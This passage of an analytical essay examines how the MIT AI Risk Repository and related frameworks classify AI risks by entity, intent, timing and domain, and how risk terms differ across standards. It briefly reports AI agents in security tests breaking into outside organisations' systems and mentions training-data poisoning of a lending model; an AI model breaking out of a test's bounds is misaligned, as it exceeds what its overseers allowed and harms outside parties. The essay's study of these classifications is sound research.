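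Most authors evidently describe the later part of the causal chain. In the subdomain for unfair discrimination, the coders labelled the cause as AI in 71% of entries and the timing as Post-deployment in 61%, with only 16% labelled Pre-deployment. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations concerned with safety during development may find the pre-deployment entries particularly relevant. A developer who read only those entries would miss most of the entries on discrimination, even though the time to fix the training data is before release.

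### A case from 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents undergoing security tests had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. If someone added this kind of event to a framework, a coder would have to label it.

The agents broke in, which points to AI as the entity, but people set the task and were responsible for keeping the test away from real systems. The coding rules conflict here. The entity label is meant to capture the *main* cause, which suggests choosing either AI or human, but the rule for risks that fit several values leads to "Other".

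Whether a risk is coded as intentional depends on whose goal counts. If an agent broke into a system as a step towards completing its task, the break-in was presumably an expected outcome of pursuing the agent's goal, but an unexpected outcome for the people running the test, who had a goal of their own. The natural reading is that the goal belongs to whichever entity the coder has already picked, so here AI goes with Intentional and Human goes with Unintentional. Two coders who disagree about the entity will therefore probably also disagree about the intent.

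The definition of timing gives a clear but not very helpful answer. If only the developers were using the agents, the risk is Pre-deployment, the same category as a coding error in an unreleased product, even though strangers suffered the damage. If the developer had been running the same test on a model already on sale, Post-deployment would be at least as defensible, though the harm to the victim would be the same.

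The rule that a risk is coded as its source presents it settles some of these cases in practice. A risk described as a badly isolated test will be coded Human, Unintentional and Pre-deployment, while one described as agents escaping from a test will be coded AI, Intentional and Pre-deployment. The database would then contain two different entries for one kind of event, and a user who filtered by entity would find only one of them.

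### Objections to the scheme

Slattery and colleagues raise several of the objections themselves. They accept that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and that a choice between Human and AI simplifies this. They refer to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose 2016 book *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a matter of whole systems. In their own results, the simplification causes the most trouble in the subdomain on people losing agency and autonomy to AI, where the labels split into 26% Human, 24% AI and 50% "Other". These risks involve both a person who hands over a decision and an AI system that makes it, so it is hard to see what a better coder could have done with only these values.

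*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by cause differently. It uses *misuse* for people who deliberately cause harm with AI, *misalignment* for AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended, and *systemic* for harm that arises from AI's connections with complex global systems and that no single actor intended. The systemic category covers some of the risks that the Repository classifies as "Other", but a developer's honest mistake has no category of its own, whereas the Repository can label it Human and Unintentional. As with the Repository, some risks remain hard to classify, and the paper acknowledges that many real risks combine several causes or resist categorisation.

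The entity label is most misleading when people read it as advice. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to human decisions with training requirements, and those attributed to AI systems with technical standards. This doesn't follow from the labels, because they record whom or what an author blamed, and the best place to intervene may be elsewhere in the causal chain. For example, most entries on discrimination are labeled AI, but training developers to check their data might well prevent more discrimination than a technical standard would.

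Timing has a similar weakness because, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, companies deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in a continuing cycle. A bank might retrain its credit model every month on the loans it approved the month before. A bias that enters the model in March would then arise after the bank deploys the March version and before it deploys the April version. Both "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment" would be correct, so the rules would classify the risk as "Other".

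Internal use makes the boundary vaguer still. If the lawyers and accountants at an AI company work with a model that the company hasn't released, they are neither its developers nor its customers. The team's definition distinguishes only between end users and developers, so whether a harm from such use counts as pre- or post-deployment depends on whether an employee can be an end user. A serious accident could happen in this period, and Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to the time after deployment may hide threats that arise during development. A label for this period of internal use would be useful.

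### How much goes under "Other"

"Other" accounts for 20% of the entity labels, 30% of the intent labels and 25% of the timing labels. The published combinations add up to only about half of the coded entries having a definite value for all three. The "Other" shares were slightly lower in the first release, at 15%, 27% and 24%. Newer frameworks may describe risks that are harder to attribute, or the coding may have drifted over time, since only one person coded each risk.

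A high share of "Other" can be accurate, and it's useful to know how often authors don't say, for example, whether a risk is intentional. *RiskNet* (2026) applies the three labels to news reports but drops "Other", so every case has to fit one of eight types, the same number Yampolskiy had. This makes the tables tidier, but the coder has to guess whenever a report doesn't give enough information to choose a label.

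The main problem is that "Other" has several meanings. For timing, it covers energy use, which the source describes as a risk both before and after deployment. It also covers an entry about "resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", for which the source gives no time at all. Many entries on environmental harm, competition between developers and AI welfare have "Other" as their timing, and Slattery and colleagues take this to imply that such risks may occur several times during development and deployment. That would follow if the coders had still been using a separate "both" category, but with the merged category, the sources may not have specified when the risk occurs.

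The trial version would have kept these cases apart. Separating them now would mean recoding up to a third of the entries for each label, which is a lot of work but much less than building the database took. For many purposes, it would be enough to distinguish "both" from "not stated".

### Would other people choose the same labels?

Slattery and colleagues report that they have not run a formal validation study of their classification with independent users, and they recommend one with coders from outside the group. They say they did "extensive calibration", meaning that they compared and discussed their decisions among themselves. They also acknowledge that having two people code every entry would have reduced the risk of error or bias.

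Testing how consistently people apply the labels would take fairly little work. Two or more outsiders would independently label the same few hundred entries, and someone would count how often they agreed. The raw percentage would overstate the scheme's reliability, because coders sometimes agree by chance. If two people assigned timing labels at random in the proportions found in the Repository (13%, 62% and 25%), they would agree 46% of the time (0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25²). For entity labels, chance agreement would be 36%.

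Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two coders agreed on 80% of the timing labels and would have agreed on 46% by chance, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63. Many researchers would call that acceptable but not impressive.

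Small disagreements also add up across the three labels. If coders agreed on each label 80% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all three for only 0.8³, or 51%, of entries. The disagreements are probably related, since a coder's choice of entity affects their choice of intent, so agreement on all three could be higher. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a count of, for example, unintentional pre-deployment risks caused by humans without knowing how many of them another coder would have classified differently.

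*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) provides some evidence about the Repository's other taxonomy, the Domain Taxonomy. The researchers labelled 300 harmful impacts from news stories by hand, using the taxonomy's seven domains, and then had OpenAI's model GPT-4o label the same impacts. The model's labels matched the human ones well, with a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.90 out of a possible 1. An F1 score combines the share of a category's labels that are correct with the share of its true members that the model finds, and macro-averaging counts every category equally.

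This shows that a model can apply the domains much as one research team did. It doesn't show that two independent teams would agree, and it doesn't involve the causal labels, which are probably harder to assign. For example, a story about a leak of medical records clearly belongs under privacy, even if the journalist never found out whether the leak was intentional.

### How ASTRA changed the scheme

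*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme for a database of AI risks in India. It focuses on "digital public goods", shared digital systems that India deploys nationally, such as the Aadhaar identity system, and starts with education and lending. It describes the Repository as a strong template but criticises it for relying largely on Western settings and commercial systems. It keeps the categories of entity, intent and timing but changes the values within them.

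Timing has three stages. *Development* covers training and gaps in the data. *Deployment* covers rollout problems, such as outputs that don't suit local conditions. *Usage* covers people's interactions with the system, including relying on it too much or using it for disinformation. The label also records where a risk originates, whereas the Repository records when it occurs. This makes it easier to classify biased training data, which clearly originates in development no matter when a customer is harmed. It would also help classify the risks of a rollout in a region where few people speak the system's language, which the Repository would label Post-deployment.

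In Aggarwal and colleagues' scheme, the entity is either the AI system or the end user. It is the AI system if the failure is intrinsic to the design, and the end user if the failure results from intentional human action, such as making a deepfake. The scheme has no category for developers, so when a developer chooses poor training data, the resulting failure belongs to the AI system. In the Repository, that choice counts as a human cause. Someone comparing the two databases might conclude that Indian and Western researchers disagree about who is to blame for bias, when they have only defined "entity" differently.

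The entity rule also makes the intent label nearly redundant, because harm from an end user is intentional by definition and design failures are mostly unintentional. The rule has no good place for people who cause harm by accident. One of the database's examples is front-line workers who follow flawed AI advice about farming without checking it locally. The workers didn't intend any harm, so under the rule the entity has to be the AI system. But the Repository's coders labelled such risks Human more often than AI, at 45% and 23% of the entries on overreliance and unsafe use.

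This is partly because Aggarwal and colleagues have a narrower subject. They include only "AI safety risks", which they trace to flaws in design, and a risk qualifies if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A deepfake qualifies because better safeguards might have prevented it, even though the user is the one who acted. Their database leaves out an autonomous weapon that kills its intended target, because the weapon is working as designed. The Repository lists autonomous weapons among the malicious uses and generally attributes them to purposeful human decisions.

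They also leave the causal labels out of their general list of risk categories and attach them only within particular domains such as lending. They argue that causes vary by domain, so giving each general category a single set of labels would create ambiguities and inconsistencies. The Repository's results support this argument. Of its privacy entries, 60% are labelled AI, 26% Human and 14% "Other", so even the most common label would be wrong for 40% of them. The Repository avoids this problem by labelling each entry separately.

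One of the lending examples is hard to classify with the shorter list of entities. State-sponsored hackers pose as a data vendor and slip manipulated loan records into the data that train a bank's AI, until it starts to treat risky transactions as safe. The act is intentional and happens during development, but the hackers are not the AI system, and calling them end users would be odd, since they supplied its data. The Repository's labels Human, Intentional and Pre-deployment fit the case.

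## Which risks do published frameworks cover, and which do they leave out?

The Domain Taxonomy shows more clearly than the causal labels which subjects the frameworks cover. Slattery and colleagues classified 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) under its seven domains and 24 subdomains.

In the table below, "share of risks" is the proportion of all entries that fall in a domain, and "share of documents" is the proportion of frameworks with at least one entry there. The figures beside the subdomains are also shares of documents.

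| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%), exposure to toxic content (33%), unequal performance across groups (16%) | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy & security | Loss of privacy (56%), security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems (34%) | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (37%), pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) | 5% | 47% |
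| Malicious actors & misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%), cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%), fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%), loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | Power centralisation (41%), inequality and worse jobs (44%), devaluation of human effort (32%), competitive dynamics (21%), governance failure (27%), environmental harm (38%) | 19% | 77% |
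| AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI pursuing its own goals (49%), dangerous capabilities (26%), lack of capability or robustness (56%), lack of transparency (30%), AI welfare and rights (3%), multi-agent risks (7%) | 26% | 78% |

Five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents: unfair discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, privacy, unreliable systems, and disinformation and surveillance. Only two documents mention AI welfare, and only five mention multi-agent risks.

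The share of documents that mention each domain depends a good deal on how the taxonomy divides risks into domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 77% of documents, but none of that domain's six subdomains appears in more than 44%. A domain with six subdomains has more ways to be mentioned than one with two. Misinformation has the lowest share, at 47%, partly because the taxonomy puts disinformation (deliberate falsehoods) under malicious actors. If the taxonomy counted disinformation as misinformation, the misinformation domain's share would be at least 51%.

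### How the categories settled

Slattery and colleagues revised Weidinger's six areas in three rounds. One coder sorted the 777 risks in the first version of the database, taking 100 in the first round, 100 in the second and 577 in the third.

The team added the seventh domain and the subdomains on competition and governance in the first round. After the second, they reworded categories that only made sense for language models. They also justified placing AI welfare under safety by arguing that "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from people as well as people from AI systems. After the third, they split one subdomain in two to separate AI systems that act against human goals from those that merely have dangerous abilities, such as persuading people or helping to develop weapons.

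Lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain after the first round, but since the second they have shared one with cyberattacks and other weapons. 60% of documents mention that shared subdomain. If autonomous weapons had stayed separate, their percentage would quite possibly have been low, and they might now be described as a neglected risk.

### How much one framework covers

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks cover between 1 and 20. These figures exclude two documents in which the team found nothing it could classify. According to the paper's document-by-document table, 15 of the other 72 cover fewer than a fifth of the subdomains and 13 cover more than half.

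The broadest framework, published in 2024 by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20 subdomains. The two narrowest cover one each: the framework on harm to nonhuman animals, which the coders placed under environmental harm, and a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks. A report on multi-agent risks has no need to cover copyright, so its low score is not a flaw. A low score means that a document is not a general checklist, which is often clear from its title.

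Coverage scores also change when the taxonomy changes. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues had the highest coverage, with 16 of 23 subdomains, or 70%. The taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, and they still cover 16, or 67%.

When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the first version, it claimed that even the most thorough framework "overlooks approximately 30% of the risks identified". That 30% is a share of subdomains. A framework gets credit for a whole subdomain if it has a single entry there, so the share of individual risks it leaves out must be much larger. A framework credited with covering fraud could have a chapter on voice cloning or only a line about plagiarism.

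Frameworks don't seem to be getting broader. The first 43 in the database cover just under eight subdomains on average, and the nine added in December 2025 cover almost the same number. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's descriptions, several of those nine concern one kind of system: chatbots, robots, or AI agents that carry out scientific research. Both general and specialised frameworks continue to appear.

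Frameworks often leave out different risks. No single framework covers all 24 subdomains, but two together do. Uuk's review of systemic risks covers 18, and Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy covers 13, including the six that Uuk's review lacks (toxic content, unequal performance, privacy, false information, fraud, and the devaluation of human effort). Weidinger's taxonomy fills these gaps because the missing categories were modelled on it. Still, the pair shows that incomplete coverage can be easier to fix than it sounds, although identifying the two documents took a database of 74 frameworks.

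### Why the number of entries is not a measure of attention

The multi-agent subdomain holds 3% of the coded entries, or about 45, which come from five documents. Unfair discrimination holds 6%, or about 90, from some 46 documents. Discrimination therefore has twice as many entries as multi-agent risks but appears in about nine times as many documents. The document count is closer to what most people mean by attention, since Hammond's report alone probably accounts for a large part of the 45 multi-agent entries.

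Toxic content accounts for more entries than the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (8% against 5%) but appears in fewer documents (33% against 60%). Frameworks that cover toxic content tend to split it into items such as hate speech, violence, extremism and pornography, each of which can become an entry. An author who is just as worried about bioweapons may list them as a single item.

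Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, the share of documents mentioning human-computer interaction rose from 41% to 52%, while the domain's share of entries fell from 8% to 7%. Concern about the domain can therefore appear to be growing or declining, depending on the measure.

Counting documents also gives a passing mention as much weight as a long analysis, and it counts overlapping papers by one group separately. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, wrote three of the twelve documents that cover unequal performance across groups. A fairer method might give each framework the same total weight, divided among its entries, although each risk in a thorough document would then count for less. The database is public, so anyone could calculate all three measures and check which risks keep their rankings, as discrimination and privacy probably would.

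Some subdomains have too few entries for their percentages to be informative. The causal shares for competitive dynamics are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 entries. The coders labelled 45% of these Unintentional and 40% Intentional, a difference of one entry. Every share for AI welfare is a third or two thirds, so the database may have only three entries on it.

### What the causal labels add up to

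The two versions compare as follows. The remaining entries in each group have the label "Other".

| Share of entries presented as | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 51% | 42% |
| Caused by humans | 34% | 38% |
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Arising before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Arising after deployment | 65% | 62% |

The share of entries with AI as their cause fell from 51% to 42%, and the change is larger among newer entries, because roughly half of today's entries were already in the 2024 version. If nobody relabelled the old entries, only about a third of the newer ones have AI as their cause, compared with about 42% that have a human cause. On that assumption, the newer entries reverse the finding that frameworks attribute risks to AI systems more often than to people.

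One explanation is the choice of documents, since later additions include two reviews of how people misuse generative AI. Another is that the coders applied the categories differently over time. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, so it would be rash to conclude that researchers have changed their views about who is responsible.

The paper also has small inconsistencies in its percentages. It gives the human share as 38% in most places and 37% in one. A supplementary note calls 42% "a majority". Another calls socioeconomic and environmental harms the most common domain, at 77% of documents, directly before giving 78% for AI system safety. The paper reports that 65 of 74 documents include a risk caused by humans and gives this as 85%, when it is 88%. Most of the percentages in that passage are correct if the divisor is 75, so somebody may have counted a header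 row as a document. These errors are a few points at most and don't affect the main findings, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a gap of one or two points.

### Two common stories

The most common combination of labels is Human, Intentional and Post-deployment, at 18% of entries. If the labels were independent, the expected share would be the product of their separate shares, 0.38 × 0.35 × 0.62, or about 8%. The next most common is AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment, at 14%, compared with an expected 9%.

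The sums across timings use the paper's rounded figures and leave out shares below 2%, which the paper doesn't print, so the AI and Intentional cell could be about a percentage point higher.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% |
| AI | 8% | 20% |

These four cells hold the roughly 60% of entries with a clear entity and a clear intent. About 70% of those entries are either intended by humans or unintended by AI, compared with about 50% if entity and intent were independent. So frameworks mostly cover people using AI to do harm and AI systems doing harm that nobody wanted. Because entity and intent overlap this much, they separate the entries less than two independent dimensions would.

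Timing adds less information, because most entries in both groups describe risks that arise after deployment. The exception is human error, where 3% of all entries are pre-deployment and 4% are post-deployment. That makes sense, because developers make many of their mistakes while building the system.

An author who doesn't explain who causes a risk usually doesn't explain why or when either. Eight per cent of entries have "Other" for all three labels, compared with the 1.5% expected if the labels were independent.

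Entity and intent may overlap because authors think of risks in terms of deliberate human misuse and unintended AI failure, in which case the less common combinations deserve a closer look. Or the overlap may come partly from the coders, whose choice of entity can influence their choice of intent.

The two less common pairings of entity and intent are more prominent in some subdomains than in others. The subdomains on AI pursuing its own goals and on dangerous capabilities supply most of the entries classified as both AI and Intentional. Human and Unintentional is the most common pairing for overreliance on AI (38% of that subdomain) and for governance failure (34%). A user looking for risks outside the two more common pairings could start with these four subdomains.

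Slattery and colleagues also looked at how consistent the labels were within each subdomain. Fraud entries are very consistent, with 77% labelled both Human and Intentional. Privacy entries are less so, with 42% labelled AI and Unintentional, 12% Human and Intentional, and the rest scattered across other combinations. They suggest that the literature on less consistent subdomains like privacy is "more contested", or that the risks themselves are more complex.

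A more mundane explanation is that some subdomains group different kinds of risk. The privacy subdomain includes both models that accidentally repeat somebody's medical records and attackers who deliberately extract them, so its labels could be mixed even if authors agreed completely about both cases.

### Is an uneven distribution a gap?

Calling something a gap in coverage requires some idea of how much coverage would be right. Slattery and colleagues write that the appropriate split between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks would depend on evidence about how frequent and severe the risks are, which lies outside their review. Neil Thompson made a similar point in MIT CSAIL's announcement, where he described the worrying case as one in which everyone focuses on one risk and overlooks others "of similar importance". The Repository can show which risks frameworks overlook, but not whether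 those risks are as important as the ones they cover.

Weidinger's taxonomy did give a rough guide to this by marking each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", with ten of each in the version that Slattery and colleagues reproduce. They kept most of the categories but dropped the marks, which would need updating by now. The project instead lets readers look up evidence from elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that shows the Repository's entries for each subdomain next to reported incidents and government documents, but leaves readers to draw the connections. Michaels and colleagues caution that limitations in the underlying databases restrict direct comparison.

 

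The evidence that frameworks neglect pre-deployment risks is weak. These risks make up only 13% of entries, but 46 of the 74 documents include at least one. The low share is not surprising, since most of the people an AI system could harm encounter it only after release. Slattery and colleagues' worry about neglected threats from development may still be right for some of them, such as a laboratory accident, but the percentage alone doesn't show it.

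The low figure for multi-agent risks may be partly an artefact. Going by the order of the paper's list, all five documents that mention them are among the last 18 to join the database. The team added the subdomain only after coding the first 56, so those older frameworks may contain similar risks under other headings. They may also have left the subject out, since few people had several AI agents working together at the time. The share is 28% among the last 18 documents, compared with 7% overall, which looks more like a new topic gaining attention than a lasting gap.

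The two documents that mention AI welfare date from 2016 and 2025, and nearly all the frameworks published in between leave it out. Slattery and colleagues think it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out that advanced AI systems are sentient. Someone who considers sentient AI very unlikely would think coverage in 3% of documents is about right, and counting documents can't settle that disagreement. Frameworks may also omit AI welfare because many authors set out to list harms caused by AI, which don't include the mistreatment of AI systems.

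Slattery and colleagues hope that their review will reduce duplication, so that fewer new taxonomies repeat the socioeconomic harms and more include neglected subjects. Whether this is good advice depends on how people use frameworks. Researchers who read the whole literature may need only one good account of job losses. But a hospital or bank may adopt a single framework, which then needs to cover the common risks even if many other lists already do. For the staff there, a missing common risk would matter more than a missing rare one.

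Finally, the 24 subdomains came from the 74 frameworks themselves, so a risk that every framework missed can't show up as a gap, and even a framework that covers all 24 may be incomplete. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports the team's warning that the database may lack some risks because the researchers have biases, new challenges keep emerging, and some risks are specific to one field.

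## Do frameworks mean the same thing by risk, hazard, harm and threat?

Counting how many frameworks include a risk works only if "risk" means the same kind of thing in each, and in many it doesn't. Some list conditions, such as models that nobody can interpret. Others list events, such as cyberattacks, or kinds of damage, such as lost jobs. Official definitions of "risk", "hazard", "harm" and "threat" also vary.

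Risk specialists gave up on a single definition of risk long ago. The textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes a 1996 talk in which the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" soon after its founding. After four years the committee concluded that "maybe it's better not to define risk" and asked only that authors explain their own usage. A later committee's *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls agreement on one set of definitions unrealistic and accepts seven definitions of risk, the first of which Slattery and colleagues use.

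### The definitions side by side

Other bodies wrote their definitions for particular readers. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) advises organisations of any kind. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014) is for people who write product safety standards. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) is part of the US AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. Golpayegani and colleagues quote the definition in the EU's AI Act, and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, reproduces one from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

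| Source | What "risk" means | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Aven and colleagues (first of seven) | "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" | Anything that people value |
| ISO 31000 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | An organisation's objectives |
| Guide 51 | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | Health, property and the environment |
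| EU AI Act | Almost the same words as Guide 51 | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| NIST | A "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences | Consequences of any kind, good or bad |
| ENISA | "the potential that a given threat will exploit vulnerabilities" | An organisation's assets |

Under the first definition, a risk exists whenever something bad could happen. Under those of Guide 51, the AI Act and NIST, a risk has a size, which depends on probability and severity. Aven and colleagues treat such combinations as ways of describing risk, not as risk itself. The Repository's entries fit the first definition but would be incomplete under the others because they include no estimate of probability or severity.

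Guide 51 and the AI Act share wording but differ on what counts as harm. For example, Uber used facial recognition to check its drivers' identities and ended a driver's contract after two consecutive failed checks. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the system failed to recognise some drivers from ethnic minorities, who then lost their work unfairly. ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so an unfair dismissal doesn't obviously qualify. It does under the AI Act, which also protects fundamental rights.

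ISO 31000 raises a different problem, because the objectives in its definition belong to the organisation that manages the risk. If a company doesn't make its customers' safety an objective, their injuries count only when they affect its other objectives, for example through lawsuits or lost sales. Soler Garrido and colleagues, whom Golpayegani and colleagues cite, warned in 2023 that this focus on the organisation fits badly with a law about people's health and rights. ISO and NIST also include good outcomes in their definitions of risk, so the chance that a product sells unexpectedly well is a risk in their sense. Hardly any list of AI risks uses the word that way.

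Definitions of "threat" also differ. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition, which FEMA reproduces, covers any "natural or manmade occurrence, individual, entity, or action" that could cause harm. Aven and colleagues note that security specialists often use the word to mean a risk source, and that in the case of an attack it can mean somebody's intention to carry it out. SEBoK's *Risk (glossary)*, a reference for systems engineers, defines a threat in the analysis of terrorism and disasters as the probability of a particular attack on a particular target. "The threat is high" could therefore mean that an attacker is dangerous or that an attack is likely.

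A vulnerability is usually a weakness that a threat can exploit. If someone plants false medical pages online, hoping that developers will train a chatbot on them, that person is the threat and the developer's failure to filter its data is the vulnerability. If the chatbot learns the same falsehood from someone's honest mistake, there is no threat in the sense of an attacker, but the advice is just as wrong.

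Translation adds to the confusion. According to the entry for "hazard" in the international technical vocabulary IEC (2013), French speakers use "risque" for both hazard and risk. A "fire hazard" in English standards is a "risque d'incendie" in French. Translating every "risque" as "risk" would therefore turn a list of hazards into a list of risks.

### One accident, several "risks"

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot tells her it is safe, but the combination raises the danger of bleeding. The definitions in this table follow Guide 51, except for "risk source", which comes from ISO 31000.

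| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination | Training data with little reliable information on drug interactions |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A model that sometimes gives false medical information |
| Hazardous situation | People, property or the environment exposed to a hazard | A warfarin patient asks the chatbot about painkillers |
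| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | She follows the wrong advice and takes ibuprofen |
| Harm | Injury or damage | Internal bleeding |
| Risk | The probability and severity of the harm | How likely such bleeding is, and how bad it would be |

The rows overlap a little. ISO allows an event to be a risk source, and Aven and colleagues treat a hazard as a risk source whose possible consequences include harm.

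In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose that a million people use the chatbot each month, 2,000 of them ask about drugs that interact with warfarin, and it answers 5% of those, or 100 people, wrongly. A pharmacist or a warning on the packet stops 80 of them from acting on the answer, and on average one of the remaining 20 has a serious bleed. The expected harm is therefore one serious bleed per million users each month.

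These numbers are made up, but they show why a hazard and a risk need separate names. If better packet warnings stopped 90 people instead of 80, the risk would halve while the hazard stayed the same. Aven and colleagues caution that expected values like this are informative only for large populations and for individual risk. For example, 0.01 expected deaths a year could describe a one in a hundred million chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people, which most people would want to know.

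Frameworks would list this accident under quite different names. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) sets out several taxonomies in one table with a "risk category" column. Steimers and Schneider's categories include technological maturity and task complexity, which are conditions that exist before anyone uses the chatbot. Uuk's include democracy, the economy and the environment, which are things that AI could damage, and a single patient's bleeding has no obvious place among them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists transparency, accountability and other qualities that a trustworthy system should have, so the risk there must be that the quality is missing.

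Irigoyen and colleagues also discuss a list of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes races between AI developers. If the chatbot's developer had skipped medical testing to beat a competitor, the case would fall under AI races in that list and under false information in Weidinger's language-model taxonomy.

The AI Act also uses "risk" to rank types of AI system. Chatbots generally fall in its "limited risk" class, where the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, while systems for medical diagnosis are "high risk". The chatbot's legal class does not change the woman's chances of bleeding.

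### How the mixture affects a synthesis

Slattery and colleagues meant the Domain Taxonomy to hold outcomes, which they describe as "specific hazards and harms". But a hazard is a possible *source* of harm, so causes got in by definition. The subdomains name at least five kinds of thing:

| What the subdomain names | Examples |
|---|---|
| A condition of an AI system | Lack of transparency, lack of robustness |
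| A capability | Dangerous capabilities |
| A social process | Competitive dynamics, governance failure |
| Something people do | Overreliance and unsafe use, fraud and scams |
| A harm | Unfair discrimination, environmental harm |

The warfarin accident could supply entries for five of the 24 subdomains. Competition pushed the developer to release early (competitive dynamics). The model was unreliable (lack of robustness), and nobody could see from its workings that it would get this question wrong (lack of transparency). It gave false information, and the patient trusted it when she should have asked a pharmacist (overreliance). Bodily injury is the reason the accident matters, but it has no subdomain of its own. It appears only in descriptions of other subdomains, such as the note that false information can lead to physical harm.

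This affects the coverage scores. An author who wrote only that patients might be harmed by following false advice would get credit for one subdomain, while an author who described each cause of the same accident would get credit for five. The second description is more useful to a developer, but it doesn't cover more accidents.

It also makes the entries hard to compare or add up. A reader can sensibly ask how severe unfair discrimination is, though the answer will vary from case to case. The same question is harder to answer for a lack of transparency, because an uninterpretable film recommender might harm nobody. And if someone estimated a 1% chance of serious harm for each of the five subdomains above, the combined chance could be from 1% to 5%, depending on how often the same accident involved more than one of them.

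The review's exclusion criteria only partly prevent this. Slattery and colleagues left out documents on abstract sources of risk and documents that discussed the consequences of AI without naming specific risks. This removes documents that deal only with sources or only with consequences, but it leaves many that fall between the two. When sorting individual entries, they set aside "damage to political and economic institutions" as too broad to code, although it names a harm more directly than "lack of transparency" does.

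### Fixing the terms with an ontology

A formal remedy is an ontology, which defines each term and its relations to the others. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which Golpayegani and colleagues built for the AI Act, has 56 classes of things and 61 relations between them. Someone recording the warfarin case would enter the chatbot as an AI system and link it to a risk. They would then link that risk to its source (the poor training data), its consequence (the patient takes the wrong combination), its impact (she bleeds) and any control, such as a test on drug questions. Software could then find every risk traced to poor training data, and a user could see that several descriptions referred to the same accident.

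The Artificial Intelligence Ontology, a separate project, has 444 concepts, but Golpayegani and colleagues point out that it has no relations to connect them. Without relations, an ontology can standardise names but can't show that one thing causes another.

AIRO contains only general terms. Its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), adds 402 more specific classes, including 118 purposes for which people use AI and 44 sources of risk. VAIR has only four consequences and five impacts, so it describes the start of the causal chain in much more detail than the end.

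Whoever fills in a risk record has to decide what to call "the risk". ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event. Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk", which puts risk in the middle of the chain leading to harm, whereas in Guide 51 it is an estimate about the harm at the end. In one of their worked examples, an imaginary exam-monitoring tool flags suspicious behaviour on a student's webcam. They record its risk as inaccuracy for people with darker skin, but another person might have recorded a false accusation of cheating.

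Golpayegani and colleagues have used the ontologies to write rules that test whether a system is prohibited or high-risk under the Act, to generate technical documentation, and to catalogue systems for the EU's register. The high-risk test depends on the system's domain, purpose and capability, who uses it, and who is subject to it. This test has been popular with other researchers, including a group at Nokia Bell Labs. IBM's researchers reused AIRO itself in Risk Atlas Nexus.

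Golpayegani and colleagues also analysed the studies that cite their original papers and report a total of 121. This total adds 63 studies citing AIRO to 58 citing VAIR, but ten appear in both groups, so the number of separate studies is probably 111. Most mention the ontologies as background or related work, while 22 of the AIRO group and 8 of the VAIR group reuse them. This is respectable for a specialised academic tool, but the ontologies are still far from being a common language for the field.

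Building the ontology took considerable work, which began in 2021 and continued through seven versions of the AI Act, the last from July 2024, while ISO and IEC were publishing new standards on AI terms and risk management. The ontology then went through a consensus process in a W3C community group, which added it to a larger vocabulary for data protection. Updates will continue, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and the official standards meant to explain its requirements were already overdue. Golpayegani and colleagues say a comprehensive ontology of AI risks wasn't feasible, and they demonstrated theirs on three cases, one of them invented.

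### Is it better to tolerate loose terms?

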